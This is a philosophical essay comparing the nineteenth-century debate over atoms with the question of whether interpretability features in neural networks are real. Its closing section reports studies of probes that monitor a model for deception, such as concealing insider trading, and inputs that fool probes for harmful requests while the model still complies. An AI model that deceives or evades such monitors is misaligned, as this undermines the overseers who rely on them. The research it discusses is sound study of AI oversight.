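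It is hard to tell whether a truth probe detects a concept or an attitude such as belief. A direction that separates true statements from false ones might be part of how a model believes things, but the model might also use it to mark what a user has claimed or what a character in a story believes. Goals are even harder to probe for because researchers have no list of a model's goals to train a probe on, whereas they can look up facts such as the capital of France.

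Some people object that AI systems can't have attitudes because they lack minds. Chalmers replies that researchers can use a broader notion of attitudes, in which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. Researchers can then attribute attitudes to AI systems without first settling whether machines have minds. But attributing an attitude in this broader sense is less informative, and researchers would still have to show which of the richer roles of belief and desire a model's states play.

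### What happens to the evidence?

Kelly argues in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing* that when training compresses text, it preserves recurring patterns but loses the link between a claim and the particular evidence for it. Suppose a model writes that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. Thousands of pages may have contributed to this sentence, some based on records and others copied from one another. The model can add a reference, but it may produce the reference the same way it produced the date, because it is likely text and not because the date came from that source.

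Kelly concludes that such outputs have the form of knowledge without the relations to evidence that normally justify it, and that better prediction can't by itself restore those relations. This mainly concerns whether we should trust what a model writes, and it doesn't show that the model fails to represent anything. Most people can't remember where they learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but they still have that belief about Canberra.

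The argument does bear on whether a model's states track truth or only what people write. If training discards the evidence, a myth repeated on many pages may affect the model in the same way as a fact that many writers have checked. Training probably doesn't discard all of it, though. Predicting text well requires some sensitivity to its source, because the same sentence is likely to continue differently in a medical journal than on a joke forum. A model might therefore keep track of which kinds of source make a claim, even if it can't identify the individual sources.

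When the evidence is in the prompt, researchers can test directly whether the model's answer depends on it. They can give a model a document that says a bridge opened in 1937, change the date to 1947 and ask when the bridge opened. If the answer changes too, it depended on the document. If the answer stays the same, the model was relying on what it had learned in training, even if it cites the document as its source.

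## How did physicists treat atoms before they could detect them?

At the end of the nineteenth century, physicists disagreed about whether atoms existed and whether physics needed them. Chemists had worked with atomic weights for decades, and the kinetic theory explained the pressure and heat of a gas by the motion of its molecules. But nobody had detected an individual atom or molecule. Ludwig Boltzmann (1844–1906), an Austrian physicist who did much to develop the kinetic theory, defended the use of atoms while admitting that his own models of them were incomplete.

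### Theories as pictures

Boltzmann thought of a theory as a mental picture that relates to phenomena as a sign relates to what it signifies (Boltzmann, 1974). In an encyclopaedia article, he wrote that our thoughts relate to things as models relate to objects, but "without implying complete similarity between thing and thought".

On this view, physicists should look for the simplest picture that represents the phenomena accurately, not for an absolutely correct theory. Boltzmann even allowed that two quite different theories might be equally correct, if they were equally simple and fit the phenomena equally well. Asking whether matter consists of atoms or is continuous then means asking which idea gives the better picture.

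Critics argued that atoms go beyond the facts, whereas an equation only describes them. Boltzmann replied that equations go beyond the facts too. His example was Fourier's equation for the flow of heat, which treats a solid as continuous. He said that to explain what the equation means, we have to start with a finite number of points, each with its own temperature. After a short time, each point takes the average temperature of its neighbours. In a thin rod, a point between neighbours at 10 and 60 degrees would go to 35 degrees. We repeat this many times, then start again with more points and shorter time steps, until adding more points makes no noticeable difference.

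Someone who insists that the solid is continuous therefore adds an untested claim that no measurement will ever be fine enough to reveal a difference from this limit. Boltzmann thought it more cautious to assume a very large but finite number of particles. His argument is a good reply to the charge that only atomists speculate. But its "atoms" are whatever small elements a calculation needs, so it doesn't show that matter comes in pieces, let alone that the pieces are the atoms of chemistry.

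Boltzmann argued for atoms because they explained and predicted so much. They helped explain the fixed proportions in which elements combine, the structure of crystals and the behaviour of gases in turbulent motion. Johannes van der Waals had used molecular theory to derive a formula that approximately described a substance in both its gas and liquid states. Physicists could also use the theory to identify experiments likely to show that an accepted equation needed correcting. Boltzmann wanted them to keep testing the theory and to drop any feature that stopped fitting the facts, including the assumption that atoms never change.

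### Mach and Ostwald

Ernst Mach, who taught in Vienna at the same time as Boltzmann, held that science should describe the relations between our observations as economically as possible. He thought atoms were at most a temporary aid to thought, like an auxiliary concept in mathematics. According to Boltzmann, Mach said that electricity is nothing but the sum of the experiences we have had of it and still hope to have.

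Boltzmann credited Mach's writings with clarifying his own views, but he doubted that economy was the aim of science. He pointed out that businesses also want to economise, yet we don't say that economy is the purpose of shops. When researchers measure the distances of stars or use microscopes to find the causes of diseases, they seem to be doing more than saving effort.

The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wanted to replace atoms with energy. He and other "energeticists" treated each form of energy as the product of two factors. For example, an expanding gas does work equal to its pressure multiplied by its change in volume. They considered mechanical models of these processes unnecessary and even harmful. Boltzmann admired the analogies between forms of energy, but thought they gave only general rules and left out most of the details that a theory of gases has to explain.

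Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, points out that the energeticists, like the atomists, postulated things that nobody could observe, including new kinds of energy that they introduced to deal with particular cases. The dispute was therefore not simply about whether to believe in unobservable things. Both sides had to connect their theoretical quantities to something that experimenters could measure.

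### The dumbbell model

One such measurement was the ratio of a gas's two specific heats. A specific heat is the heat needed to warm a given quantity of the gas by one degree. At constant volume, all the heat goes into the motion of the molecules. At constant pressure, the gas also expands and pushes back its surroundings, which takes extra heat.

The kinetic theory predicts the ratio from f, the number of independent ways in which a molecule can move. It relies on equipartition, a theorem of classical mechanics on which each way of moving holds the same average energy. For one mole, a standard number of molecules, this energy is ½RT, where R is a constant and T is the absolute temperature. Warming a mole by one degree therefore takes (f/2)R at constant volume, and the expansion at constant pressure takes a further R. The ratio is:

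γ = [(f/2)R + R] / [(f/2)R] = (f + 2)/f

A smooth sphere can move in three independent directions, and collisions can't change its spin, so f is 3. A rigid dumbbell, two atoms a fixed distance apart, can also rotate about two axes, so f is 5. If the atoms can also vibrate, f rises to 7, because a vibration stores energy both in motion and in the stretching of the bond.

| Model of a molecule | f | Predicted ratio |
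|---|---|---|
| Smooth sphere | 3 | 1.67 |
| Rigid dumbbell | 5 | 1.40 |
| Rigid body of irregular shape | 6 | 1.33 |
| Vibrating dumbbell | 7 | 1.29 |

For common gases such as oxygen and nitrogen, whose molecules have two atoms, the measured value is about 1.40. James Clerk Maxwell had calculated 1.33 for molecules that could also rotate. Van Fraassen reports that Maxwell concluded in 1860 that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis". Boltzmann later pointed out that Maxwell had overlooked molecules with a single axis of symmetry, such as dumbbell-shaped ones, for which the theory gives exactly 1.4.

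The ratio for spheres, 1.67, had also seemed to count against the theory. When Rudolf Clausius calculated it, no known gas had that ratio, and he concluded that no gas had such simple molecules. August Kundt and Emil Warburg then measured 1.67 in mercury vapour, and other researchers found it in the newly discovered gases argon and helium. All three gases consist of single atoms.

But physicists had good evidence that molecules were more complicated than dumbbells. A glowing gas gives off light of sharply defined colours, which appear as lines in its spectrum. Physicists took these lines as a sign of vibrations inside the molecules, and by equipartition each vibration should have absorbed a share of the heat. One vibration would lower the ratio to 1.29, and dozens would bring it close to 1. The model therefore worked only if the vibrations existed but for some reason absorbed no heat, and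 van Fraassen notes that critics derided this as an ad hoc departure from mechanics.

In 1895, Boltzmann suggested two possible solutions. The first was that the light came from vibrations in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and not from the molecule itself. The second was that the atoms in a molecule vibrated but exchanged energy with its other motions so slowly that the exchange took days or even years. Boltzmann admitted that these hypotheses were imperfectly proved. He wanted only to show that the problem might have a solution, and he expected the true one to be better than his.

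Quantum theory eventually solved the puzzle. A molecule can take up vibrational energy only in steps of a certain size, and at room temperature, collisions between oxygen or nitrogen molecules rarely supply enough energy for one step. Boltzmann had been right to leave the vibrations out of the calculation, but for the wrong reason. In 1911 Einstein still described a version of the puzzle in *The Problem of Specific Heats*, this time about electric charges that move inside an atom but add nothing to its specific heat. He wrote that Planck's work on radiation had unexpectedly shed light on such problems.

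The philosopher Henk de Regt uses Boltzmann's work to argue that scientists can understand something through a theory without believing that the theory is literally true. On his account, they need a theory that lets them see roughly what will happen without calculating it exactly. For instance, if we picture a gas as moving molecules, we can see that heating it in a closed container will make them hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. The dumbbell gives a similar insight into the ratio of specific heats. The more ways a molecule can absorb heat, the less difference the extra work of expansion makes, and the closer the ratio gets to 1.

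The example supports de Regt's claim that an incomplete model can provide understanding. It is weaker evidence that a wholly false model can, because the dumbbell model was correct in several respects, including the number of atoms in the molecule. Physicists in the 1890s used the model even though they couldn't tell which parts were correct.

### Was Boltzmann a realist?

Boltzmann's readers disagree about whether he believed in atoms. In his foreword to Boltzmann's collected essays, the physicist S. R. de Groot agrees with the historian Martin Klein that Boltzmann did not claim that gases "really" consisted of atoms. Boltzmann's biographer Engelbert Broda considered him a realist who believed in a material world independent of our minds. De Groot suspects the two readings differ less than their labels suggest.

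Boltzmann sometimes sounds like a realist. In 1895 he wrote that the kinetic theory agrees with the facts in so many respects that "we can hardly doubt" that certain entities fly about in gases, and that we can roughly determine their number and size. But he then asked whether anyone could seriously expect them to behave exactly like the rigid bodies of mechanics. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Ludwig Boltzmann (1844–1906)* (2010), he ended a paper two years later by echoing Galileo, saying of molecules, "but they do move!"

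Ribeiro and Videira, in *Theory assessment and reality in Boltzmann's epistemological thinking*, call Boltzmann a moderate realist. On their reading, he thought that an external world exists and constrains our theories, but that no theory copies it completely and several theories may represent the same part of it. They quote de Regt's similar view that Boltzmann was a "flexible" realist, who remained committed to atoms in general but did not claim that his dumbbell model represented real molecules in every respect. Wilholt, in *Ludwig Boltzmann's mathematical argument for atomism*, rejects the view that Boltzmann defended atoms for merely pragmatic reasons.

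De Regt's reading fits the 1895 paper best, because there Boltzmann separates the claim that molecules exist from claims about what they are like. It fits the 1899 essay less well, where he says that two different theories could be equally correct. He may have changed his mind. When he republished his essays in 1905, he warned that his views had shifted over the years and that he had left each essay as a record of what he thought at the time.

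### Perrin's measurements

John Dalton's atomic theory of 1808 had a gap that took a century to fill. Chemists could measure the proportions in which elements combine, but they couldn't work out the relative weights of the atoms in a compound without knowing its formula. Water contains eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen, so an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom if each molecule has one atom of each element, but 16 times as much if it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom.

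In 1811, Amedeo Avogadro proposed that equal volumes of any gases, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. This helped chemists find formulas and relative weights, but to find the weight of a single molecule they needed Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a mole.

Jean Perrin, a French physicist, obtained N from grains of resin suspended in water. Through a microscope, such grains jitter constantly, which physicists call Brownian motion. According to the kinetic theory, water molecules are striking them from all sides. Perrin supposed that the grains behaved like very large molecules, in which case they should thin out with height as the atmosphere does:

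n₂/n₁ = exp(−N w h / RT)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of grains at two levels, h is the difference in height, and w is a grain's weight after subtracting the upward push of the water. Everything except N is measurable. In one series, for every 100 grains at the lowest level, Perrin counted about 12 at a level 90 thousandths of a millimetre higher. The grains weighed about 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons in water, and RT at room temperature is about 2,440 joules, so:

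N = RT × ln(100/12) / (w h) ≈ 7 × 10²³

Einstein had meanwhile worked out how far a grain should drift. If a grain has radius r and the liquid has viscosity η, the average squared distance that it moves in one direction over a time t is:

⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηrN)

When Perrin's team tracked individual grains, this formula gave nearly the same value of N. In his book *Atoms* (1913), Perrin compared more than a dozen estimates of N, based on phenomena such as the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and the decay of radium. They fell between about 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

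Because of these results, Ostwald announced in 1909 that he accepted atoms, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had also been sceptical, declared that the chemist's atom was now a reality. Many philosophers think they were right to change their minds, because the agreement would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were no molecules to count.

Van Fraassen disputes this account of what Perrin had shown. He points out that Perrin's calculations took the kinetic theory for granted and added further assumptions. Perrin himself said he could not assert without hesitation that a visible grain behaves like a large molecule, only that the idea was plausible enough to explore. His models mostly treated molecules as perfectly hard and elastic spheres, which physicists already knew to be inaccurate. So Perrin can't have shown that the theory he used was true.

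A realist could answer that he showed only that molecules of some kind exist. Van Fraassen replies that the bare hypothesis of atomic structure is too vague to test. Measurements can test a theory only if it includes a definite claim about molecules, such as how their speed depends on temperature.

Van Fraassen argues that Perrin gave atomic theory what he calls empirical grounding. For a theory to have this, scientists must be able to determine the value of every significant quantity in it from measurements, with the theory's help, and different methods must give the same value. The theory passed a real test because the grains' behavior doesn't depend on the theory, so the results could have disagreed. Van Fraassen concludes that Perrin ended the dispute about whether physics would do better without atoms.

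To illustrate his reading, he cites the end of Perrin's monograph. If one law gives N in terms of the motion of grains and another gives it in terms of the decay of radium, we can set the two expressions equal. N then drops out, leaving a relation between things we can observe.

Van Fraassen is convincing about why physicists wanted these measurements and how much theory they involved. But his reading doesn't explain the relation between grains and radium, which is just as surprising after N is eliminated. Molecules would explain it. He doesn't think science has to explain every regularity by something unobservable, so the remaining disagreement is about the purpose of science rather than about Perrin.

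### Constructive empiricism

Van Fraassen set out his general position in *The Scientific Image* (1980). According to *Saving the Appearances*, a review in the London Review of Books, he takes scientific realism to combine two claims: that we should read theories literally, and that accepting a theory means believing it is true. Earlier critics of realism mostly denied the first claim and treated talk of electrons as indirect talk about instruments. Van Fraassen denies only the second, so he reads statements about molecules literally but thinks a physicist can accept the kinetic theory without believing that molecules exist.

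She must believe that the theory is empirically adequate, which means that all its claims about observable things are true, including claims about things that nobody ever observes. She also commits to working with the theory and using it to explain new results. Her beliefs therefore differ from a realist's, but she may do the same work in the laboratory.

On this account, something is observable if people could perceive it with their unaided senses in the right circumstances. Jupiter's moons are observable because an astronaut who went there could see them without a telescope, but nobody could see a molecule unaided from any distance. Van Fraassen compares the trail of a jet in the sky with the trail of a particle in a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which droplets form along a particle's path. We could see the jet itself if we looked more closely, but we can only infer the particle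 from its trail.

Critics object that this line is arbitrary. We can look through a window, a pair of glasses, a magnifying glass and a microscope, and there is no obvious point at which seeing turns into inferring. Van Fraassen answers that a vague distinction can still have clear cases on both sides, as "bald" does. That defends the distinction but not the importance he gives it, since it is hard to see why the limits of human eyesight should determine what we have reason to believe exists.

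A second objection is that nobody can check all of a theory's claims about observable things either, since some concern distant galaxies and the remote future. If we may go that far beyond the evidence, the objection runs, we may also believe in molecules. Van Fraassen agrees that no evidence could establish empirical adequacy, but he says the debate is about the aim of science, not about what evidence can prove. A theory can't be true unless it is empirically adequate, so believing only that it is adequate is always less risky than believing it is true. Whether the extra risk is worthwhile depends on how much we value explanations, and the two sides probably disagree about that.

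### Success without miracles

The best-known argument for realism comes from Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. Clausius's calculations about molecules, for example, gave the right specific heat for gases that nobody had yet discovered. This would be amazing if there were no molecules, but we should expect it if molecules exist and are roughly as the theory describes.

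Van Fraassen replies that scientists discard theories that fail, so the ones that survive are bound to be successful, just as the animals alive today are bound to be good at surviving. This explains why the theories we have are successful, but not why a particular theory goes on to predict things that played no part in its selection.

Colin Howson raised a more serious difficulty. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 theories that scientists might propose are true. All 10 succeed, and so do 5 per cent of the 990 false ones, which is about 50. Then only 10 of the roughly 60 successful theories are true, even though a true theory is twenty times as likely to succeed as a false one. The argument therefore needs an assumption about how often scientists propose true theories, which is what realists and their critics disagree about. Some accounts of Perrin's reasoning face the same problem. According to van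 Fraassen, Peter Achinstein's version starts by assuming that the atomic hypothesis is at least as likely as not.

### Successful theories that were false

In 1981, Larry Laudan listed once-successful theories that scientists no longer believe. His list included the theories that heat is a fluid called caloric and that light is a wave in an ether. He argued that because successful theories have so often been wrong about unobservable things, the success of current theories is poor evidence that the unobservable things they describe exist.

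Boltzmann had met an early form of this argument. Opponents of atoms appealed to what he called a "historical principle", that people soon replace the views they most admire. Boltzmann answered in 1899 that this principle, if reliable, would also predict the downfall of the rival theory, energetics. He added that history shows some achievements are permanent, even if later scientists extend and alter them.

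But Boltzmann also gave examples of why we should be careful about treating a successful prediction as proof of a theory. Wilhelm Weber had explained electricity by particles that act on one another directly at a distance, with a force that depends on their motion. Henry Rowland then found that moving charges act differently from stationary ones, and Edwin Hall found that a magnet deflects a current inside a conductor. Both effects fitted Weber's theory or a modified version of it, but by then physicists had abandoned it in favour of Maxwell's.

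Many realists now defend belief only in the parts of a theory that produce its success. Augustin Fresnel, for example, thought light was a vibration in an elastic ether, and derived equations for how much light glass reflects. Maxwell's theory has no such elastic ether, but it leads to the same equations. These realists would say we should have believed in the equations, or in the structure they describe, but not in the ether.

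This fits many historical cases, but it's much easier to identify the essential parts of a theory after it has failed. Maxwell considered the ether one of the best-supported entities in physics, and most of his contemporaries would have called it essential to any wave theory of light. Someone who believes only in the essential parts of a current theory needs a way to identify them now.

### Things that scientists can use

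Ian Hacking looked for that kind of evidence in experiments rather than theories. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he describes physicists measuring the electric charge on a small niobium ball. They changed the charge by spraying the ball with electrons or positrons, the electrons' positively charged counterparts. Hacking wrote, "If you can spray them then they are real."

Hacking points out that physicists build devices that rely on what electrons do, and use those devices to study something else, such as a force they don't yet understand. They may disagree about the correct theory of the electron and still agree on the few causal properties that make the device work. Hacking therefore believes in electrons without believing any complete theory about them. This helps with the argument from past failures, because a tool can remain useful after the theory about it changes. Physicists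 still use electrons, for example, although they have given up J. J. Thomson's 1897 description of the electron as a tiny particle obeying classical mechanics.

By this standard, Boltzmann's contemporaries had weak grounds for believing in atoms, and even Perrin measured the effects of molecules without using individual molecules as tools. The evidence is much stronger now. In 1989, for example, IBM researchers used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's initials.

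The main reply to Hacking is that experimenters need a theory to know what they are manipulating. An engineer in 1800 could have warmed one body with heat from another and said that she was moving caloric between them. Her intervention would have worked, but there was no such fluid. Hacking can answer that she lacked the detailed control that physicists have over electrons, and didn't use caloric's own properties to investigate anything else. That difference is real, but it is a matter of degree. A successful intervention shows that something responded to it, but the experimenter needs further evidence that it was the thing she had in mind.

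## Should features be believed in or only used?

Researchers can read every number that a neural network computes, so they can't doubt activations on the grounds that nobody has detected them, which was one reason physicists could doubt atoms. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare researchers with this access to a physicist who knows every particle and force in the universe and can move each atom at will. They still describe features as unseen entities that researchers must posit, "like subatomic particles in physics".

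The comparison with particles is misleading in one respect. A physicist who posits a particle claims that something exists which she hasn't detected. A researcher who posits a feature for plural nouns can write down its direction as a list of numbers, and that direction exists because every list of the right length is a direction in activation space. People can still disagree about whether the later layers use that direction as a unit and whether it represents plural nouns.

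### What counts as observable in a network?

Van Fraassen counts something as observable only if people could perceive it with their unaided senses. Words on a screen are observable in this sense, but activations aren't, because they are tiny electrical states inside a chip. This puts activations in the same class as molecules, although nobody seriously doubts what values the activations have.

We could instead count only inputs and outputs as observable. That suits a customer who can send questions to a company's model but can't read its activations. But the company's engineers can read the activations as easily as the outputs, so this definition describes who has access to the network rather than the network itself.

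If we count activations and the results of interventions as observable, an empirically adequate theory must be right about nearly everything interpretability researchers measure. An empiricist who accepts such a theory of BERT might believe that switching a certain state from *verb* to *noun* makes BERT accept the sentence about waltzes. A realist would add that the state represents part of speech. The two would disagree about much less than Boltzmann and Mach did, because they would agree about all of BERT's parts and their effects.

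Van Fraassen might object that adequacy concerns only what actually happens, not what would happen after an edit that nobody makes. The objection matters less for networks than for gases, because researchers can make almost any edit they want to a network and run the same input again.

### An empiricist theory of a black box

Müller, Toborek and colleagues, in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, count only inputs and outputs as observable. They ask what a scientific theory of a classifier would look like if the classifier's reasoning were hidden, and turn empirical adequacy into three criteria. The theory must agree with every output observed so far, it must predict the classifier's outputs on new inputs well enough for the user's purposes, and there must be an algorithm for revising the theory when a new output contradicts it.

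Their program, CoBoT, builds such theories out of boxes. One of their networks sorted abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes using seven measurements. CoBoT went through the shellfish one at a time:

1. Record the class that the network gives the shellfish.
2. Use an attribution method to find the measurements that mattered most, up to a limit of k.
3. If no box for those measurements contains the shellfish, make a new box for it, and merge this with nearby boxes of the same class where possible.
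4. If a box contains the shellfish but has the wrong class, break the box into its separate observations and merge them again, so that no box mixes classes.

Each finished box is a rule, for example that the network outputs "class 2" whenever the length and weight both fall within certain limits. With k set to 2, CoBoT processed 1,671 shellfish, updated its theory 328 times and finished with 72 boxes. On new shellfish, the theory matched the network's output 87 per cent of the time. Another 11 per cent of the shellfish fell outside every box, and 2 per cent fell in a box whose class differed from the network's output. The network classified only 64 per cent of shellfish correctly, but this doesn't count against the theory, which should predict the network's outputs, including its mistakes.

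A theory that fails on 13 per cent of new cases is not empirically adequate by van Fraassen's standard. Müller and colleagues replace that standard with a threshold the user chooses. This is sensible for engineers, but the user then accepts a theory she expects will need repair.

Their treatment of the network's internals is more debatable. They want the theory to reflect how the network reaches its answers, which they call internal fidelity, but they class this as a pragmatic virtue, like having short rules. They also treat the choice of attribution method as pragmatic, because methods often disagree and there is no principled way to tell which is correct.

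Müller and colleagues' results varied with the attribution method. For the abalone network, integrated gradients produced 18 sets of important measurements. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs around one input, produced 6. The two methods must have selected different measurements for at least some shellfish, yet the resulting theories matched the network's outputs 87 and 91 per cent of the time. On data about breast tumours, LIME found nothing that supported the network's output for 56 per cent of inputs, so they recommend integrated gradients for that data.

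These networks had four hidden layers of 32 units each, and anyone with the weights could check which measurements the units respond to and what happens when that response changes. How a network reaches its answers is therefore a factual question that researchers can investigate, and treating it as a matter of preference gives up on answering it. Convenience might be the only basis for choosing an explanation of how a network works if its inside were hidden.

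### The case for belief

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network contains something that an explanation can get right. The world has regularities, they reason, and so does the data people collect from it, so a network that does well on new inputs must have learned some of them. Its internal structure therefore contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour, and the researcher's job is to extract it. By "structure" they mean compressibility. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions.

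They use this idea to distinguish two standards for explanations. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the network. An explanatorily faithful one also goes through the same steps, so its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer.

The method taught in schools for 36 + 59 is to add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry 1. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recount in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that researchers at Anthropic found something different inside a language model. One feature was active for a last digit of 5 and another for sums of roughly 40 and 50, and together they gave 95. The school method predicts the right answer but describes steps that the researchers didn't find. A realist would say that anyone who uses it to explain the model is mistaken.

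This argument makes it plausible that a network which generalises has some structure, but it doesn't show that only one description fits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the underlying explanation is unique, yet they accept that the best explanation for a person depends on what she already understands and wants to do. Someone certifying a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a chatbot. These views are compatible, just as a country has one coastline even though it looks different on maps at different scales. Matching an explanation's steps to lists of activations is a harder problem. Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match a network to any algorithm for its task, so the definition favours one explanation only if researchers can justify limits on the mapping.

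A realist who trusts labelled features must also assume that people can understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss "alien concepts", which affect what a model does but which people could never grasp, even with good explanations. The strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important to a model's behaviour, and the weak form is that people can understand most of it. They don't argue for either form, but think interpretability would face insurmountable obstacles if the weak one were false. Realism about atoms never needed such an assumption, since physicists in the 1890s could believe in atoms without the concepts that quantum theory later used to describe them.

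Hacking's argument from manipulation seems to offer the realist more direct support, since researchers routinely change activations. But his standard for believing in a thing was that scientists use it to investigate something else. Li and colleagues came close when they edited squares in Othello-GPT to find out which ones affected a given move. Most steering experiments only show that a direction has an effect, and sparse autoencoder features are often poor tools even for steering. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues in which asking a model to mention a concept, or training it to, worked better than raising the matching feature's activation.

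Manipulating a thing also doesn't by itself show that it represents something. Richmond makes this point in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, in reply to some philosophers who think neuroscientists have settled the debate about representations in the brain by observing and manipulating them. Richmond argues that these experiments confirm that the things exist, but not that they have the property that the word "representation" names. Similarly, you can stub your toe on a tree even if no single property makes something a tree.

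Richmond's objection is even stronger for networks, because the existence of the direction was never in doubt. An edit can show that the direction has effects, provided that the edit works through a route the network normally uses. Showing that the direction represents something takes a separate argument. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer part of that argument by counting a state as capable of misrepresentation if researchers can copy information into it and make the model mistake one input for another. But an error that researchers cause doesn't show that the state is ever in error when they don't intervene.

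### Do different methods and models agree?

Perrin convinced sceptics that atoms exist by getting nearly the same value of Avogadro's number from very different phenomena. The closest counterpart for networks would be finding the same features with different methods or in separately trained models.

The evidence so far is mixed. Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared individual units in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting points. Between 1 and 5 per cent of the units had counterparts in the other models that were active on the same inputs, and these units were usually easy to interpret. This doesn't rule out more shared features, because two models could have the same directions but spread them across their units differently. Sparse autoencoders are used to find such directions, but many of their features don't recur when they are trained again on the same model.

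Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. They measured how often items that were closest together in one model's activations were also closest together in the other's. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, even though the two kinds of model had learned from different kinds of data. But the best score was only about 0.16, where 1 is a complete match, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the mismatch was noise or a real difference. The measure also compares whole activations, so a higher score wouldn't confirm any particular feature.

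Even close agreement between methods would be weaker evidence than Perrin's. Probes, concept activation vectors and linear edits all depend on finding a direction, and researchers often use the same labelled examples for all three. Perrin's methods shared fewer assumptions and could easily have given different numbers. The tests of the nearest-noun unit agreed with one another even though they were all misleading.

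Different models may also have similar features because many of them are trained on much the same text. If ten of them have a feature for legal language, we learn that such a feature is useful for predicting that text. We still have to test a particular model to find out whether it relies on the feature for a certain task.

A test closer to Perrin's would compare a predicted quantity with a measured one. Suppose activations along some direction average 3 for plural subjects and −2 for singular ones. If the later layers use this direction to tell whether the subject is singular or plural, adding about 5 along it for a singular subject should be enough to change "is" to "are". Researchers could predict the size of the edit from the probe and then measure the size needed in several kinds of sentence. If the verb changed only after they added 50, the network would probably not be using the direction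 in the way the label suggests.

### Must the evidence single out one explanation?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the search for a network's one true algorithm as a kind of scientific realism. The paper favors the pragmatist view, which values explanations as models for prediction and control. But it also argues that interpretability struggles partly because its evidence often fits several incompatible explanations equally well.

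The paper separates this problem from three others. Results may vary between runs, even the best available explanation may fit badly, or researchers may measure one thing and make a claim about another, as when they treat decodability as evidence that a network computes a concept. Standard statistics can deal with variation between runs, and comparisons with random networks can expose many mismatches between measurement and claim, but neither helps when two explanations fit all the evidence.

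The risk of accepting a false explanation also grows with the number that researchers consider. Suppose each of 100 wrong explanations has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A sparse autoencoder with tens of thousands of features offers far more than 100 candidates.

Two incompatible explanations of a network can fit the same data. This is a problem for realists because the explanations can't both be true. It is also a problem for instrumentalists, who only want an explanation that works, because the two can make different predictions about new inputs. For example, a probe that has learned length instead of tense will fail on a short review in the past tense.

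An instrumentalist can stop investigating earlier than a realist, though. She has no reason to choose between two explanations that make the same predictions for every input and edit she will ever use, but a realist who wants to know what the network represents still has a reason to choose.

### Features as aids to discovery

Peng and colleagues make the best case for using features without believing in them. They argue that sparse autoencoders are useful mainly for finding unknown concepts, rather than for tasks in which people already know the concept.

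Sparse autoencoders have performed poorly at detecting known concepts. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that probes on autoencoder features did no better than probes on the original activations of Gemma-2-9B. Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts, and four simpler methods beat the autoencoder. Peng and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder does poorly because its reconstruction loses information. After such results, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give less priority to sparse autoencoders.

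Features have worked better for discovery. Rajiv Movva and colleagues used them to study what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an autoencoder on numerical summaries of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for instance that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. Other researchers used an autoencoder to compare two versions of a language model called OLMo 2 and found that the larger version was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

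The researchers don't have to trust the autoencoder in these cases, because they can check each hypothesis without it. If a feature's label is wrong, they will find that headlines fitting the label don't get more clicks. Their conclusions about readers depend on the clicks, just as the finding about fat cells and diabetes depended on measured distances.

This defence has two limits. First, checking can remove false hypotheses, but it can't reveal concepts that the autoencoder missed. That may not matter to a newspaper, but Peng and colleagues also propose using autoencoders to find a model's undesirable behaviours, and the autoencoder might miss the most dangerous one. Second, the hypothesis is sometimes about the model itself. In the experiment on how Claude plans its poems, a feature for "rabbit" became active after a line ending in "grab it", before Claude wrote the next line, and the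 researchers used interventions to confirm that Claude had planned the rhyme. They could treat the autoencoder as only a tool for finding the feature, but their conclusion is still a claim about what happens inside the model.

### Probes as monitors

Companies could also use probes to watch for unwanted behaviour while a model runs. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B, then tested them in more realistic situations, such as one where the model conceals insider trading. A probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses when its threshold was set to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The researchers considered this promising but not yet a robust defence.

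An instrumentalist can say that such a monitor works regardless of what the model represents. A smoke alarm is useful even though it detects smoke rather than fire, and a probe could likewise be useful by detecting something that merely accompanies deception. The operator needs to know how often the probe is right, which tests can measure.

The tests are weaker evidence about inputs that differ from the ones tested. Luke Bailey and colleagues (2024) searched for altered inputs that would fool probes trained to detect harmful requests. In many cases, the share of harmful requests that the probes caught fell from 100 per cent to zero, while the model still complied with 90 per cent of the requests. The model could therefore behave in the same harmful way without the pattern that the probes had learned to recognise.

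A realist about features can possibly explain when a monitor will fail. An attacker can easily remove the state that the monitor's probe reads and keep the deception if that state is only a by-product, but not if the model must use it to deceive. Operators therefore have a reason to test whether deception stops when they remove that state. Even if it does, the monitor could still fail, because the model might have a second way of deceiving that the test didn't reveal.

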